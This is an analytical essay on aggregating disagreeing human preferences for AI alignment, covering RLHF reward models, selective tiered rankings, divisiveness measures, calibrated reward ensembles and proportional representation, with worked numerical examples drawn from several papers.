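Weaker training doesn't fix the problem. Forty people rank C first and nobody ranks B first, yet the model gives B more often than C at every positive value of β. The variety that remains at β = 1 comes from the reference policy, not from people's preferences. If the reference policy had given C 90 percent of the time and A and B 5 percent each, the trained model would give C 86 percent of the time at β = 1 and A 87 percent of the time at β = 10.

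Producing A and C in proportion to their support would require something other than one score per response, such as several reward models. Nash learning, which trains on the pairwise shares without turning them into scores, would also choose A here, because A is the Condorcet winner.

### An experiment with the raters' disagreement left in

The arithmetic shows what the method can lose, but not how much this affects a real model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of handling disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale, and about three people judged each response.

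The researchers then made five versions of the toxicity data and trained seven language models on each, using direct preference optimization. This method adjusts a language model from pairs of responses without first fitting a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the models before this training, where a larger drop is better.

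| What the training data kept | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than keeping only the majority's rating. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

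The experiment gives strong evidence against majority labels but much weaker evidence for keeping dissent visible. Averaging the ratings did about as well as keeping every one, and an average hides who disagreed just as a Borda score does. In addition, the experiment measured toxicity, which can fall without the model representing any minority's views better.

The amount of data may explain part of the difference. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, about three times as many ratings as a version with one per response. The version that required full agreement was smaller still, because people's ratings differed on about 85 percent of the responses. But the averaged data also had one rating per response and did nearly as well as the full set, so quantity can't be the whole explanation.

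GPT-4o-mini's toxicity judgments matched those of human experts 85 percent of the time. That is reasonable for comparing averages but less reassuring for studying disagreement, because a single automated judge applies one standard of toxicity.

### Acceptable answers that lose

Asking people to choose between two responses can also hide that they would accept either. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. A system that rewards only the more popular answer loses the other.

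Twenty Malaysians took part in their study. For each of 107 prompts, on subjects such as religion, language and work, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three judges. Picking only the most accepted response would have discarded the others. For example, the third response in each set was the most accepted on only 14 prompts, but a majority accepted it on 73.

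The 79 percent figure doesn't by itself show that the responses appealed to different groups. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65 percent. If each judgement had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80 percent of the prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. Some, for instance, valued a discarded answer because it explained the tension between national identity and the language of private companies.

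Judges can also accept more than one response without disagreeing. On 23 prompts, all three judges did so, and picking a single winner discarded an acceptable response without overruling any judge.

Chua and colleagues describe the second-best response being discarded, but they didn't train a reward model, which would instead give that response a slightly lower score. The response would be lost later, if strong training pushed the language model towards the top score. They present the study as a test of whether the problem can occur, and say it included too few people to estimate how often it does in Malaysia.

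### Averaging people's preferences instead

A developer could fit a separate model to each person and then average the models. Researchers proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online project that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Each person's model is a list of weights on features of the outcome, such as the number or age of the people saved, and the car follows the average weights.

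Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what a minority gets from this. They assume two groups, each with identical members, and treat each group's weights as an arrow of length 1. If the angle between the arrows is θ, the groups disagree about a share θ/180° of all choices. The averaged arrow points somewhere between them, and the minority wins the disputes in which the averaged arrow sides with it. For a group split 60 to 40, their model gives these results:

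| Angle between the groups | Choices they disagree about | Disputes the forty win |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |
| 170° | 94% | 11% |

The 40 percent minority always wins less than 40 percent of the disputes, and its share falls as the disagreement grows. It wins when it sees a large difference between the options and the majority sees little. Those cases become rare when the groups are nearly opposite, because whatever matters to one group matters almost as much to the other.

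Misreporting makes things worse for the minority, because the majority can exaggerate its position until the average matches what it wants, whatever the minority reports. The majority therefore wins every dispute in a stable outcome, where neither group could do better by changing its report. With a 60 to 40 split, a stable outcome exists only if the angle is below about 138 degrees. Replacing the average with a median of each weight removes the reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

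The analysis is a proof about a simple model, so it is limited by its assumptions. It assumes uniform groups, but real groups vary internally. In the data of Ali and colleagues, women disagreed with each other about toxicity roughly as much as men did, and liberals and conservatives each disagreed among themselves. The percentages also assume that dilemmas are equally likely to point in any direction, while real ones may cluster around a few issues. Finally, averaging individual models differs from fitting one reward model to everyone's choices, so the table doesn't show how much a minority loses in ordinary RLHF.

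### Where people largely agree

The main defence of a single score is that it works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the Bradley-Terry formula as a useful approximation that often performs well, and Halpern and colleagues accept that the approach has succeeded on tasks where people largely agree. On such tasks most disagreement is probably error, which pooling tends to cancel, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. If 95 of 100 people choose the correct dose of a medicine and five misread the question, a model that always gives the correct dose is better than one that represents the five.

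With pooling, each person also needs to judge only a few pairs, whereas modeling each person's preferences separately requires many more answers from everyone.

How widely this defence applies depends on how often people agree, and neither study with human raters establishes that. Ali and colleagues found differing ratings on 85 percent of responses, but they counted any difference on the five-point scale, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". They also chose prompts about gender and took the responses from a model without safety filters. Chua and colleagues chose prompts on which they expected Malaysians to differ. People probably agree much more about whether a piece of code runs or a translation is accurate.

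Developers often use one reward model for all of these requests. To find out where a single score is safe, they need several people to judge the same responses, and they need to record how many people gave each judgement instead of keeping only the majority label.

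## Rankings that leave contested comparisons open

Once we know how many people take each side of each comparison, a ranking can include the comparisons that few people oppose and leave the others open. *Selective Preference Aggregation* (Kadekodi, Mc Tavish and Ustun, 2025) proposes a rule of this kind, which sorts options into tiers and ranks them only against options in other tiers.

The group chooses a dissent limit τ, from zero to just under 50 percent. A comparison can appear in the result only if the share of people who do not support it is no more than τ. Among all the tiered rankings that respect the limit, the rule selects the one with the most comparisons.

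"Fail to support" is slightly broader than "oppose". Kadekodi and colleagues describe the limit as a cap on how many people hold the opposite preference, but their algorithm also counts people who are indifferent. If 59 people prefer A to B and 41 think they are equally good, a limit of 40 percent keeps A and B in one tier, even though nobody prefers B to A.

### From votes to tiers

The algorithm has four steps:

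1. For every two options x and y, count the people who like x at least as much as y.
2. Draw an arrow from x to y if that count is more than τ times the number of people. The arrow means that y can't go above x, because too many people would fail to support it.
3. Wherever arrows lead from one option to another and back again, directly or through other options, put all the options on that loop in one tier.
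4. Arrange the tiers so that the remaining arrows all point downwards.

Step 4 always has exactly one answer. Each person likes x at least as much as y, or y at least as much as x, so the two counts for a pair add up to at least the size of the group. At least one count therefore exceeds any limit below 50 percent, so every pair has an arrow.

In the running example, sixty people rank A over B over C over D, and forty rank C over B over A over D. At a limit of 39 percent, forty people are enough for an arrow, so arrows run in both directions between each pair of A, B and C, and the three share a tier. Everyone ranks D last, so no arrows run from D to the others. The result is "A, B and C together, above D", and it is the same at every limit below 40 percent. At 40 percent, forty people are no longer enough for an arrow. The remaining arrows run from A to B, from A to C, from B to C and from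 all three to D, which restores the full ranking A, B, C, D.

A difference of one percentage point in the limit therefore decides whether the result shows the forty's disagreement at all. A group can avoid depending on one limit by publishing the results for every limit, which Kadekodi and colleagues show how to compute efficiently. Here there are only two results, and the change between them comes at 40 percent, so readers can work out that 40 percent of people object to at least one comparison among A, B and C.

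With the three equal groups in a majority cycle, no choice of limit helps. Below one-third, each group of 33 is large enough to force an arrow, so all the arrows run both ways. From one-third upwards, only the majority's arrows remain, but they form a cycle, so step 3 still merges the three options. The result is coherent, but it no longer shows that a two-thirds majority agreed on each comparison.

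### Who can block a comparison

The oligarchy theorems imply that a rule that leaves some comparisons open must give everyone a veto if it treats people alike and meets the other conditions. With a limit of zero, this rule lets any one person block a comparison. With a limit of 40 percent, blocking takes 41 people out of 100, so the rule must break at least one of the conditions. Merging breaks two, weak Pareto and independence.

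Both failures appear when sixty people rank A over C over B and forty rank B over A over C. All 100 prefer A to C. But at any limit below 40 percent, B has arrows to and from both A and C, so all three share a tier and the ranking no longer shows the unanimous preference for A over C. If B is removed from the ballot, A ranks above C again. A limit of zero therefore doesn't show every comparison on which all users agree, although Kadekodi and colleagues write that it does. A tiered ranking cannot put A above C and leave B unranked against both, as the Pareto dominance rule would.

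However, adding an option never deletes an arrow, so it can merge tiers but can't split them or reverse their order. Someone who adds options strategically can therefore remove a comparison but can't reverse it, whereas in the earlier example of Borda's method, three reworded copies of A were enough to move A past B.

The rule also guarantees that a Condorcet winner will be alone in the top tier if the limit is close enough to 50 percent.

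The limit applies to each comparison separately, so more people can disagree with some part of the ranking than with any single comparison. Suppose a ranking with a 10 percent limit places A and B above C and D, which makes four comparisons. Out of 100 people, the same ten might reject all four, or a different ten might reject each one. For example, ten people who rank B over C over A over D would reject only the placement of A above C. If a different ten reject each comparison, forty people object to some part of the result. Kadekodi and colleagues prove that the number of people who disagree with at least one comparison is at most n²/4 times the number the limit allows, where n is the number of options. With four options, this gives the forty people in the example. With twenty options and a 1 percent limit, the bound no longer rules out everyone disagreeing with at least one comparison.

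### Missing answers

People often don't compare every pair of options. The rule treats a missing answer as indifference, so it counts against ranking either option above the other. Every comparison in the ranking would therefore stay, in the same direction, whatever the missing answers turned out to be. Suppose 70 people prefer A to B, 20 prefer B to A, and 10 haven't answered. At a limit of 25 percent, the two options share a tier, because up to 30 people might turn out to prefer B. At a limit of 30 percent, A goes above B.

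This caution becomes a problem when each person sees only a few options, as on most online platforms. If fewer than half of the people have compared a pair, no permitted limit can directly separate the two options. Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that all the options may then end up in one tier, and call this intentional because any claim could turn out to be wrong.

### Tests on five sets of rankings

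Kadekodi and colleagues tried the rule on votes for the best basketball coach, fans' rankings of seasons of the television show *Survivor*, published rankings of American law schools, computer science departments ranked by output in five subfields, and a Japanese survey about sushi. The last three columns show the share of pairs that the selective ranking compares at a limit of zero, that share at the highest limit below 50 percent, and the number of tiers at that highest limit.

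| Data | Options | People or sources | Pairs compared, limit zero | Pairs compared, highest limit | Tiers, highest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches | 7 | 100 | 0% | 71.4% | 4 |
| *Survivor* seasons | 39 | 6 | 5.1% | 57.5% | 5 |
| Law schools | 20 | 5 | 59.5% | 95.8% | 15 |
| Computer science | 175 | 5 | 0% | 4.5% | 3 |
| Sushi | 10 | 5,000 | 0% | 100% | 10 |

Only the sushi data produced a complete ranking, and this required overruling nearly half of the respondents on some comparisons. (The paper gives the necessary limit as 48 percent in one place and 49.98 percent in another.) The four standard methods also produced sushi rankings, but those rankings don't show how close the votes were. In the law school data, Stanford and Yale share the top tier even at the highest limit, whereas the standard methods each rank a single school first.

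The four standard methods were Borda's, Copeland's, Kemeny's and MC4. Kemeny's method looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons, and MC4 ranks options by simulating a random walk among them. The researchers randomly deleted 10 percent of the individual preferences, or reversed 10 percent of them, and repeated each test 100 times. The selective rankings never reversed a comparison. In the worst trial with reversed preferences, Kemeny's method reversed 45.8 percent of its law school comparisons, while the other three standard methods reversed at most 3.7 percent.

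The selective rankings lose comparisons in exchange for this stability. According to the paper's appendix, at the highest limit, deleting 10 percent of the preferences typically erased every comparison in four of the five data sets, including the whole sushi ranking. This is to be expected, because a deleted preference counts as dissent and many comparisons were already close to the limit. The test shows that the rule avoids contradicting itself, but a comparison that readers rely on may be missing the next time the ranking is computed.

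In another experiment, Kadekodi and colleagues used selective aggregation to prepare training data. They started with a public data set in which 123 people had labelled 350 chatbot conversations as toxic, benign or unsure. They combined five people's labels in different ways, trained a small language model on each version, and compared its predictions with the other 118 people's labels. The error rate, averaged over false alarms and misses, was 39.9 percent with selective aggregation and 44.5 percent with a version of Borda's method.

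That is a modest improvement from one random choice of five people, and it isn't evidence for the dissent limit. People had labelled conversations one at a time, so most comparisons between conversations were ties. The researchers therefore changed the rule to ignore ties and note that τ then loses its usual meaning.

### What a shared tier can mean

A tier is supposed to tell readers that people disagree. Kadekodi and colleagues write that readers can "immediately tell" that a share of at least τ have conflicting preferences over options in the same tier. But A and B share a tier at every permitted limit in all of these cases:

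| | Prefer A | Prefer B | Equally good | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Indifference | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

In a more awkward example from the paper's appendix, one person thinks i and z are equally good and both are better than j. The other thinks i is best and that z and j are equally good. Neither prefers an option that the other ranks lower, and both think i is better than j. Yet the ties produce a loop of arrows, and all three options share a tier at every permitted limit.

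A tier therefore needs the table's four counts for every pair inside it. With these counts, readers can tell conflict, indifference and missing answers apart, and can see when the rule has merged a pair that people agree about. Readers also need this distinction to decide what to do. If people are indifferent, picking either option harms nobody, and if nobody has answered, the remedy is to ask. If people are in conflict, any choice overrules somebody, which the group may or may not be willing to accept.

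Even with these counts, readers couldn't tell the two blocs from the scattered group of 100, because both have the same vote totals on every pair and therefore the same tiers.

### Calculating divisiveness

Divisiveness, which the first section described in words, separates the two groups. Colley and colleagues define it for an option a, with m options and n people, as

Div(a) = 1/(m − 1) · Σ [4 · n(a over b) · n(b over a) / n²]^α · |s(a, those who prefer a to b) − s(a, those who prefer b to a)|

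The sum runs over every other option b. n(a over b) is the number of people who prefer a to b, and s is a's average Borda score within a group, scaled from 0 to 1. The part in square brackets is 1 when the two groups are equally large and shrinks as one of them gets smaller. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the groups' relative sizes matter. If everyone ranks a and b in the same order, the term for b is zero.

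In the running example, comparing A with B and with C splits the people into the same groups of sixty and forty. The sixty put A above all three rivals, which gives A a score of 1 in that group. The forty put A above D only, which gives it a score of 1/3. The gap is therefore 2/3 for both comparisons, and it is zero for D, where everyone agrees. With α at zero, A's divisiveness is (2/3 + 2/3 + 0)/3, or 0.44. Setting α to 1 multiplies each 2/3 gap by 4 × 60 × 40/10,000 = 0.96, which gives a divisiveness of 0.43.

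The parameter hardly matters for a group of forty, but it makes a large difference for a very small one. If fewer people rank C over B over A over D and everyone else ranks A over B over C over D, the divisiveness of A is:

| Dissenters out of 100 | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

A low score at α = 1 could come from a lone dissenter or from a large group that disagrees mildly. I think it is better to publish the unweighted score with the size of the smaller group than to choose a value for α.

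A simpler measure is the variance of an option's position across people's rankings. Ouaguenouni and colleagues compare it with divisiveness for one option among fifteen. They don't rescale the Borda score, so divisiveness can be as high as 14.

| Where people rank the option | Variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Every position equally often | 18.7 | 5.3 |
| Half first, half last | 49 | 14 |
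| 5% first, 95% last | 9.3 | 14 |
| 19% first, 19% last, the rest in the middle | 18.7 | 5.3 |

The option with devoted support from 5 percent of people gets a lower variance score than one that people rank at random. It gets the maximum divisiveness score, but so does an option that splits people evenly. Neither measure separates random rankings from those of a group in which 38 percent hold extreme and opposite views. Readers who want to know about such groups need the distribution of positions, at least for the most important options.

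Divisiveness scores are also sensitive to missing data. In simulations with more than about ten options, Colley and colleagues found that randomly deleting 10 to 20 percent of the comparisons lowered the correlation between the true and computed divisiveness rankings to below 0.5. A divisiveness ranking can therefore be wrong when data are missing, whereas a selective ranking leaves comparisons out.

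People can also manipulate the scores. To make an option look divisive, an outsider can submit pairs of fake rankings that copy the group's order, except that one puts the option first and the other puts it last. With eight options and random preferences, adding about 35 percent more rankings made the least divisive option look the most divisive. That many fakes might be noticed in a large poll, but the method was deliberately simple, and a more sophisticated attack might need fewer.

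### How many people to ask

To calculate divisiveness, a platform needs the first-place shares in every set of three options. It can collect them without storing anyone's full ranking, by asking each person to compare two options and then compare the winner with a third. Ouaguenouni and colleagues call this a chain and work out how many people it takes to estimate every share within a margin of error ε, with probability 1 − δ that they are all that accurate:

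N = C · ln(6C/δ) / (2ε²)

where C is the number of possible sets of three. With ε and δ both at 5 percent, N is about 4,900 people for four options and 230,000 for ten.

Full rankings require fewer people. One person's ranking of ten options gives the favourite in all 120 sets of three, so by the same bound about 1,900 people are enough. But each person has to make at least the equivalent of 22 pairwise comparisons instead of two. A platform with many casual visitors can use chains, while a committee or a citizens' panel does better with rankings. These numbers of people guarantee the accuracy, but fewer may be enough in practice.

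Very small groups require the largest samples, because an error of up to five percentage points can completely hide a group of 3 percent. Reducing the margin to one point takes 25 times as many people, which means about 48,000 full rankings or 5.7 million chains. The calculation also assumes that everyone answers truthfully and without mistakes. Real surveys contain mistakes, and a 1 percent minority is hard to distinguish from a 1 percent rate of careless answers.

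If preferences are single-peaked on a known line, pairwise votes are enough. On the line A, B, C, the share of people who rank B first is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who prefer A to B. For the two blocs, that is 60 minus 60, or zero, which is correct. The scattered group has the same pairwise votes, but 20 percent of its members rank B first. The formula fails for this group because some members don't fit the line, which an organiser can't tell from the pairwise votes alone. The organiser can skip the extra questions only if they already know that the line fits everyone.

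### Conflicts between particular people

Divisiveness shows which options people disagree about, while *Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2026) shows which people disagree. It represents each person, or other source of rankings, as a point in a graph. Each person ranks the options they have seen. A line joins two people if they have options in common and the analyst requires them to agree. The line is in conflict if they order their shared options differently. The incompatibility index is the number of conflicting lines, and the list of those lines shows who disagrees with whom.

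Three people whose rankings form a majority cycle all disagree with each other, so the index is 3. Joining every pair of the 100 people in the running example gives 4,950 lines, of which 60 × 40 = 2,400 are in conflict. The scattered group has 3,800 lines in conflict, so the index can distinguish the two groups. It can also reveal very small groups. If 99 people agree and one dissents, 99 lines are in conflict, and all of them meet at the dissenter.

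A line between two people is in conflict whether they differ on one pair of options or on all of them, so the index soon nears its maximum when there are many options. In Sargsyan's simulation of a committee with 50 voters and eight options, 174 of 179 lines were in conflict, which does little to show the committee where its serious disagreements are. The result also depends on which lines the analyst draws. Sargsyan's graph joined only about 15 percent of the possible pairs of voters, and a dissenter joined only to people of the same opinion doesn't show up at all.

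An index of zero doesn't guarantee that a common ranking exists. Suppose Ann has seen only A and B and prefers A, Bob has seen only B and C and prefers B, and Cat has seen only C and A and prefers C. No two of them have compared the same pair, so they can't disagree, but no ranking satisfies all three. To catch such cases, Sargsyan adds a test that combines several people's preferences in one graph of options and looks for a loop. A loop means that no single ranking can satisfy everyone, and any disagreement over a pair creates a loop.

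Sargsyan designed the method for combining data from search engines, reviewers or raters with incomplete views, where a disagreement is an error to find and fix. In a group whose members really differ, the same graph would show whom to persuade or pressure. Publishing the graph identifies who objected, while publishing a dissent rate of 1 percent shows only that somebody did.

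## Keeping several models and giving each group a proportional share

A tiered ranking leaves out the comparisons that people dispute, so it doesn't help anyone who has to choose between A and C. A group can instead keep several complete orderings and record the weight of each. In the running example, the shared reference would contain the order A, B, C, D with a weight of 0.6 and the order C, B, A, D with a weight of 0.4.

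### Matching the share on every pair

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose this for reward models. They use a set of k reward functions, called an ensemble, with weights α₁ to αₖ that add up to 1. Each function scores every response to a prompt and therefore ranks them all. The ensemble's predicted share for response y over response z is the total weight of the functions that score y higher:

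p̂(y over z) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(z)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when function j scores y above z, and 0 otherwise. If p* is the true share of people who prefer y to z, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

average of (p̂(y over z) − p*(y over z))² ≤ ε

The average runs over prompts and over pairs of responses that an existing model writes for them.

In the example, the first function ranks A over B and B over C, and the second reverses that order. The predicted share is therefore 60 percent for all three pairs and 100 percent for each comparison with D, so the error is zero. A single function can give only one ranking. If it gives the majority's ranking, it predicts 100 percent where the true share is 60 percent, a squared error of 0.16 on each contested pair.

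That comparison overstates the ensemble's advantage, because a developer can also read probabilities off a single reward model. The Bradley-Terry scores fitted to this example predicted 57, 57 and 63 percent, with a squared error of only about 0.001. The ensemble's advantage comes in the next step of training. Strong training on the single set of scores produces a language model that nearly always answers A. If the developer instead trains strongly on each reward function separately, one model answers A and another answers C, and the developer still has the ensemble's weights.

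### How many functions are enough

Halpern and colleagues prove that 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are always enough. This number doesn't depend on how many people or responses there are.

The proof uses a random sample of k people, with each person's own reward function given a weight of 1/k. If a share p of the population prefers y to z, the sample's expected squared error is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). This bound holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over pairs. At least one possible sample must do as well as the average sample, so a suitable ensemble exists.

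| Typical error in a predicted share | ε | Functions that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 0.04 | 7 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 25 |
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 100 |
| 1 point | 0.0001 | 2,500 |

A developer can't use the proof to find the ensemble, because nobody observes people's reward functions. Halpern and colleagues also show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard, even for one prompt when every true share is known. No efficient algorithm can always find one unless a large class of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard turns out to be easy.

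The average error can also be low when an ensemble ignores a small group. Suppose 90 people hold one ranking and 10 hold its exact reverse. A single function that follows the 90 has an error of 0.1² = 0.01, so an ensemble allowed that much error can leave out the 10 entirely.

A second theorem lets developers deliberately remove some minority views. Halpern and colleagues worry that an ensemble may contain extreme functions that endorse behaviour most people would strongly reject. They measure how often each function disagrees with a randomly chosen person about a random pair, and call it an outlier if that rate exceeds β times the lowest achievable rate plus a margin that is zero when calibration is perfect. For any β of at least 2, outliers carry at most 1/(β − 1) of the total weight, and a developer can remove them all while keeping the calibration error below (√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

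This measure doesn't distinguish an extreme view from an unpopular one. If eighty people hold one ranking and twenty hold the reverse, the majority's function disagrees with a random person 20 percent of the time and the minority's 80 percent of the time, or four times as often. With β at 3, the minority's function is an outlier, and removing it leaves an ensemble that looks unanimous. The forty people in the running example keep their function, because it disagrees with people only one and a half times as often as the majority's.

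### Learning the functions without group labels

One way to build an ensemble is to sort people by age, country or past answers and fit a reward model to each group. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that small groups supply too little data. Their method instead needs only the share of people who chose each response in a pair. Measuring that share requires several people to judge each pair, and many data sets keep only the majority's choice.

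The method adds one function at a time. The developer trains the first function directly on the vote shares. For each later function, the developer subtracts the ensemble's predictions from the true shares, trains the new function on the difference, and recalculates all the weights to minimize the total error. Training can stop when an extra function no longer improves predictions on held-out data.

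In the running example, the first function would learn the order A, B, C, D. On its own, it predicts that everyone prefers A to B, which is 40 points too high, so the next function learns to put B above A. It learns to reverse the other two contested pairs for the same reason, and the recalculated weights can then settle at 0.6 and 0.4. But the first function makes no error on D, so the second function can't learn from the remaining errors that D belongs last. This is one reason to treat the method as a heuristic, as Halpern and colleagues describe it.

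They tried it on four public data sets, training eight functions on each from an 8-billion-parameter language model.

| Data set | Pairs | Average raters per pair | Average size of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM (automated scores) | 263,256 | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% |

The benchmark was an ideal single function that picks the majority's choice on every pair. Ensembles of two to four functions had lower calibration error than this benchmark on new prompts in all four data sets, and the gains tapered off at around six functions. The benchmark has one advantage, since it is given the majority's choices and the ensembles have to predict them.

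But this benchmark is easy to beat where raters are closely divided. On MultiPref, the majority averages 63 percent, so always siding with it gives an average squared error of at least 0.37², or about 0.14. Predicting a 50–50 split for every pair would give at most 0.065. Two equally weighted functions would make that prediction if one ordered responses at random and the other reversed that order. Beating the benchmark therefore doesn't show that the functions have captured real points of view. A comparison with the probabilities from a single reward model would be more informative.

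Halpern and colleagues also had the functions rank 100 responses to each of 50 prompts to check whether the functions differed. The rankings were clearly distinct, though most alike for the Reddit summaries. Functions that had learned only noise would also have produced distinct rankings, so this test rules out duplicates but doesn't show that each function represents anyone's preferences.

A developer can also keep one model and make it less decisive where people disagree. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues report disagreement on 39 percent of the examples in MultiPref and 24 percent of those in HelpSteer2. Their method pulls the model towards each response in proportion to its support, so its preference stays near 50 percent on disputed pairs. This avoids false confidence, but the training target is the same whether people are split into two firm camps or are undecided. The method also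 gives raters less weight the further they are from the consensus, and none beyond a cut-off.

### A bloc that may not exist

Pairwise data can't establish that the weights 0.6 and 0.4 are the sizes of two groups. Suppose nobody ranks C over B over A, 20 percent of people hold each of the other five rankings of A, B and C, and everyone still puts D last.

| | Two blocs | Five rankings |
|---|---|---|
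| Prefer A to B, A to C, B to C | 60% each | 60% each |
| Rank A first | 60% | 40% |
| Rank B first | 0% | 40% |
| Rank C first | 40% | 20% |
| Hold C over B over A | 40% | 0% |

The same two functions are perfectly calibrated to both populations, but nobody in the second population holds the ranking that carries 40 percent of the weight. If a system picked a function at random by weight for each answer, it would give C twice as often as people in that population rank it first, and would never give B, the favourite of 40 percent of them. Any mixture of the two populations also has the same pairwise shares, so the data are consistent with anywhere from zero to 40 percent of people holding that ranking.

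Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures of opinions can produce the same shares, and they aim for any calibrated ensemble, not the true one. They also prefer small ensembles because these need less computation and data. In this case, that preference would favour the two invented blocs over the five real groups. An ensemble can therefore show accurately how many people dispute each comparison but misdescribe who they are.

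Linking each person's answers would make the two populations distinguishable again, because only people who hold the missing ranking choose both B over A and C over B.

Asking people for their favourite of the three also works. Anyone who prefers A to B without ranking A first must hold C over A over B. Subtracting those people from everyone who ranks C first leaves the share who hold C over B over A:

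share(C first) − [share(A over B) − share(A first)]

This gives 40 − (60 − 60) = 40 percent for the two blocs and 20 − (60 − 40) = 0 for the five rankings. With more options, knowing people's favourite of three is no longer enough to recover every ranking, and asking for full rankings is the surest remedy.

### Putting an ensemble to use

Halpern and colleagues describe several ways of turning an ensemble into answers. A system can show all its models' answers side by side, combine them into one statement, let each user choose a model, or draw a model at random according to the weights.

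These methods differ in what a reader learns about dissent. A reader who sees answers A and C side by side, with their weights, learns that people disagree, what they disagree about, and how large each side may be. A random draw gives C its share over thousands of conversations, but a person who receives A once sees no sign of C. If each user picks a model, the forty who prefer C can get it every time, but they may never learn that sixty others get something else.

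Compared with one reward model, an ensemble requires another round of training for each function, plus a language model to train and store for each. Showing every answer also requires running every model. Halpern and colleagues think that on some highly contested questions, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reflecting the population's preferences.

### A fair claim on five places

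If a shared reference has room for several items, a group can ask how many of them each minority should get. *Justified representation*, which Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced in 2015, sets a minimum for votes in which people approve as many items as they like. If n people choose k items, then among any n/k people who all approve the same item, at least one must approve something in the final set.

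Suppose 100 people choose five discussion topics. Sixty approve topics A1 to A5, and the other forty approve C1 to C5. Taking the five topics with the most approvals would fill the list with A1 to A5. Justified representation gives a group of 100/5 = 20 people a claim to one place if they agree on a topic, so the list must include at least one of the forty's topics. Extended justified representation, a stronger version, gives a group twice that size a claim to two places if they agree on at least two topics. The forty can therefore claim two places, and the sixty can claim the other three.

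The claim depends on agreement within the minority as well as on its size. If the forty consisted of four groups of ten that approved entirely different topics, none would be large enough to claim a place. The claim also depends on the length of the list. With two places, a claim requires fifty people, and with one place it requires all hundred, so the conditions guarantee a minority nothing when the group must choose a single option.

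### Estimating group shares from comparisons

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* applies proportionality to a system that can give different answers on different occasions. It sorts people by their first choice and asks that each favourite appear roughly as often as people rank it first. Its method learns from pairwise comparisons alone and meets four conditions:

- Monotonicity: moving an answer up in someone's ranking never makes it appear less often.
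- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred one appears at least as often.
- Population-proportional alignment: how often each answer appears, divided by the share of people who rank it first, never falls below a guaranteed level α.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its rankings can't push its favourite above a limit that depends on the group's size.

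Since pairwise data don't reveal first choices, the method starts from an upper bound. Everyone who ranks an answer first also prefers it to each rival. The share of people who rank it first therefore can't exceed its support in its weakest comparison, which the paper calls u. The method then gives each answer a probability in proportion to its bound:

π(yᵢ) = uᵢ / (u₁ + … + u_M)

In the running example, u is 60 percent for A, 40 for B, 40 for C and 0 for D. These add up to 140, so A appears about 43 percent of the time and B and C about 29 percent each. The result is the same for the five-ranking population, since its pairwise shares are identical:

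| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices, two blocs | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| First choices, five rankings | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Answers given to both | 43% | 29% | 29% |

In both populations, every answer appears at least 71 percent (100/140) as often as people rank it first. Because of this caution, the two blocs get B in 29 percent of answers, although nobody in either bloc ranks it first. If A and C were the only options, the bounds would add up to 100 percent and the shares would be exactly right.

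The guarantee gets weaker as the number of possible answers grows. If people split 50–50 on every pair, pairwise data can't distinguish between the M answers, so the cautious choice is to give them all equally often. But half the people might rank one answer first and the other half rank it last. That answer should appear half the time but would appear only 1/M of the time, which is 2/M of its proportional share, or 10 percent of that share with twenty answers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that no method based on pairwise data can guarantee more in every case.

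Near-duplicates also cause trouble here. Suppose three reworded copies of A are added and people split evenly between any two versions. Each version then has a bound of 50 percent, so the four versions together take 200 of the 280 parts. The sixty now get a version of A in 71 percent of answers, while C falls to 14 percent.

### What misreporting can achieve

If each group cares only about how often its favourite appears, it does best to rank that favourite first, but it can still gain by lying about the rest. Suppose the forty claim to prefer C, then A, then B, then D. Everyone now appears to prefer A to B, so B's bound drops to zero. C's share then rises from 29 to 40 percent, and A appears the other 60 percent of the time.

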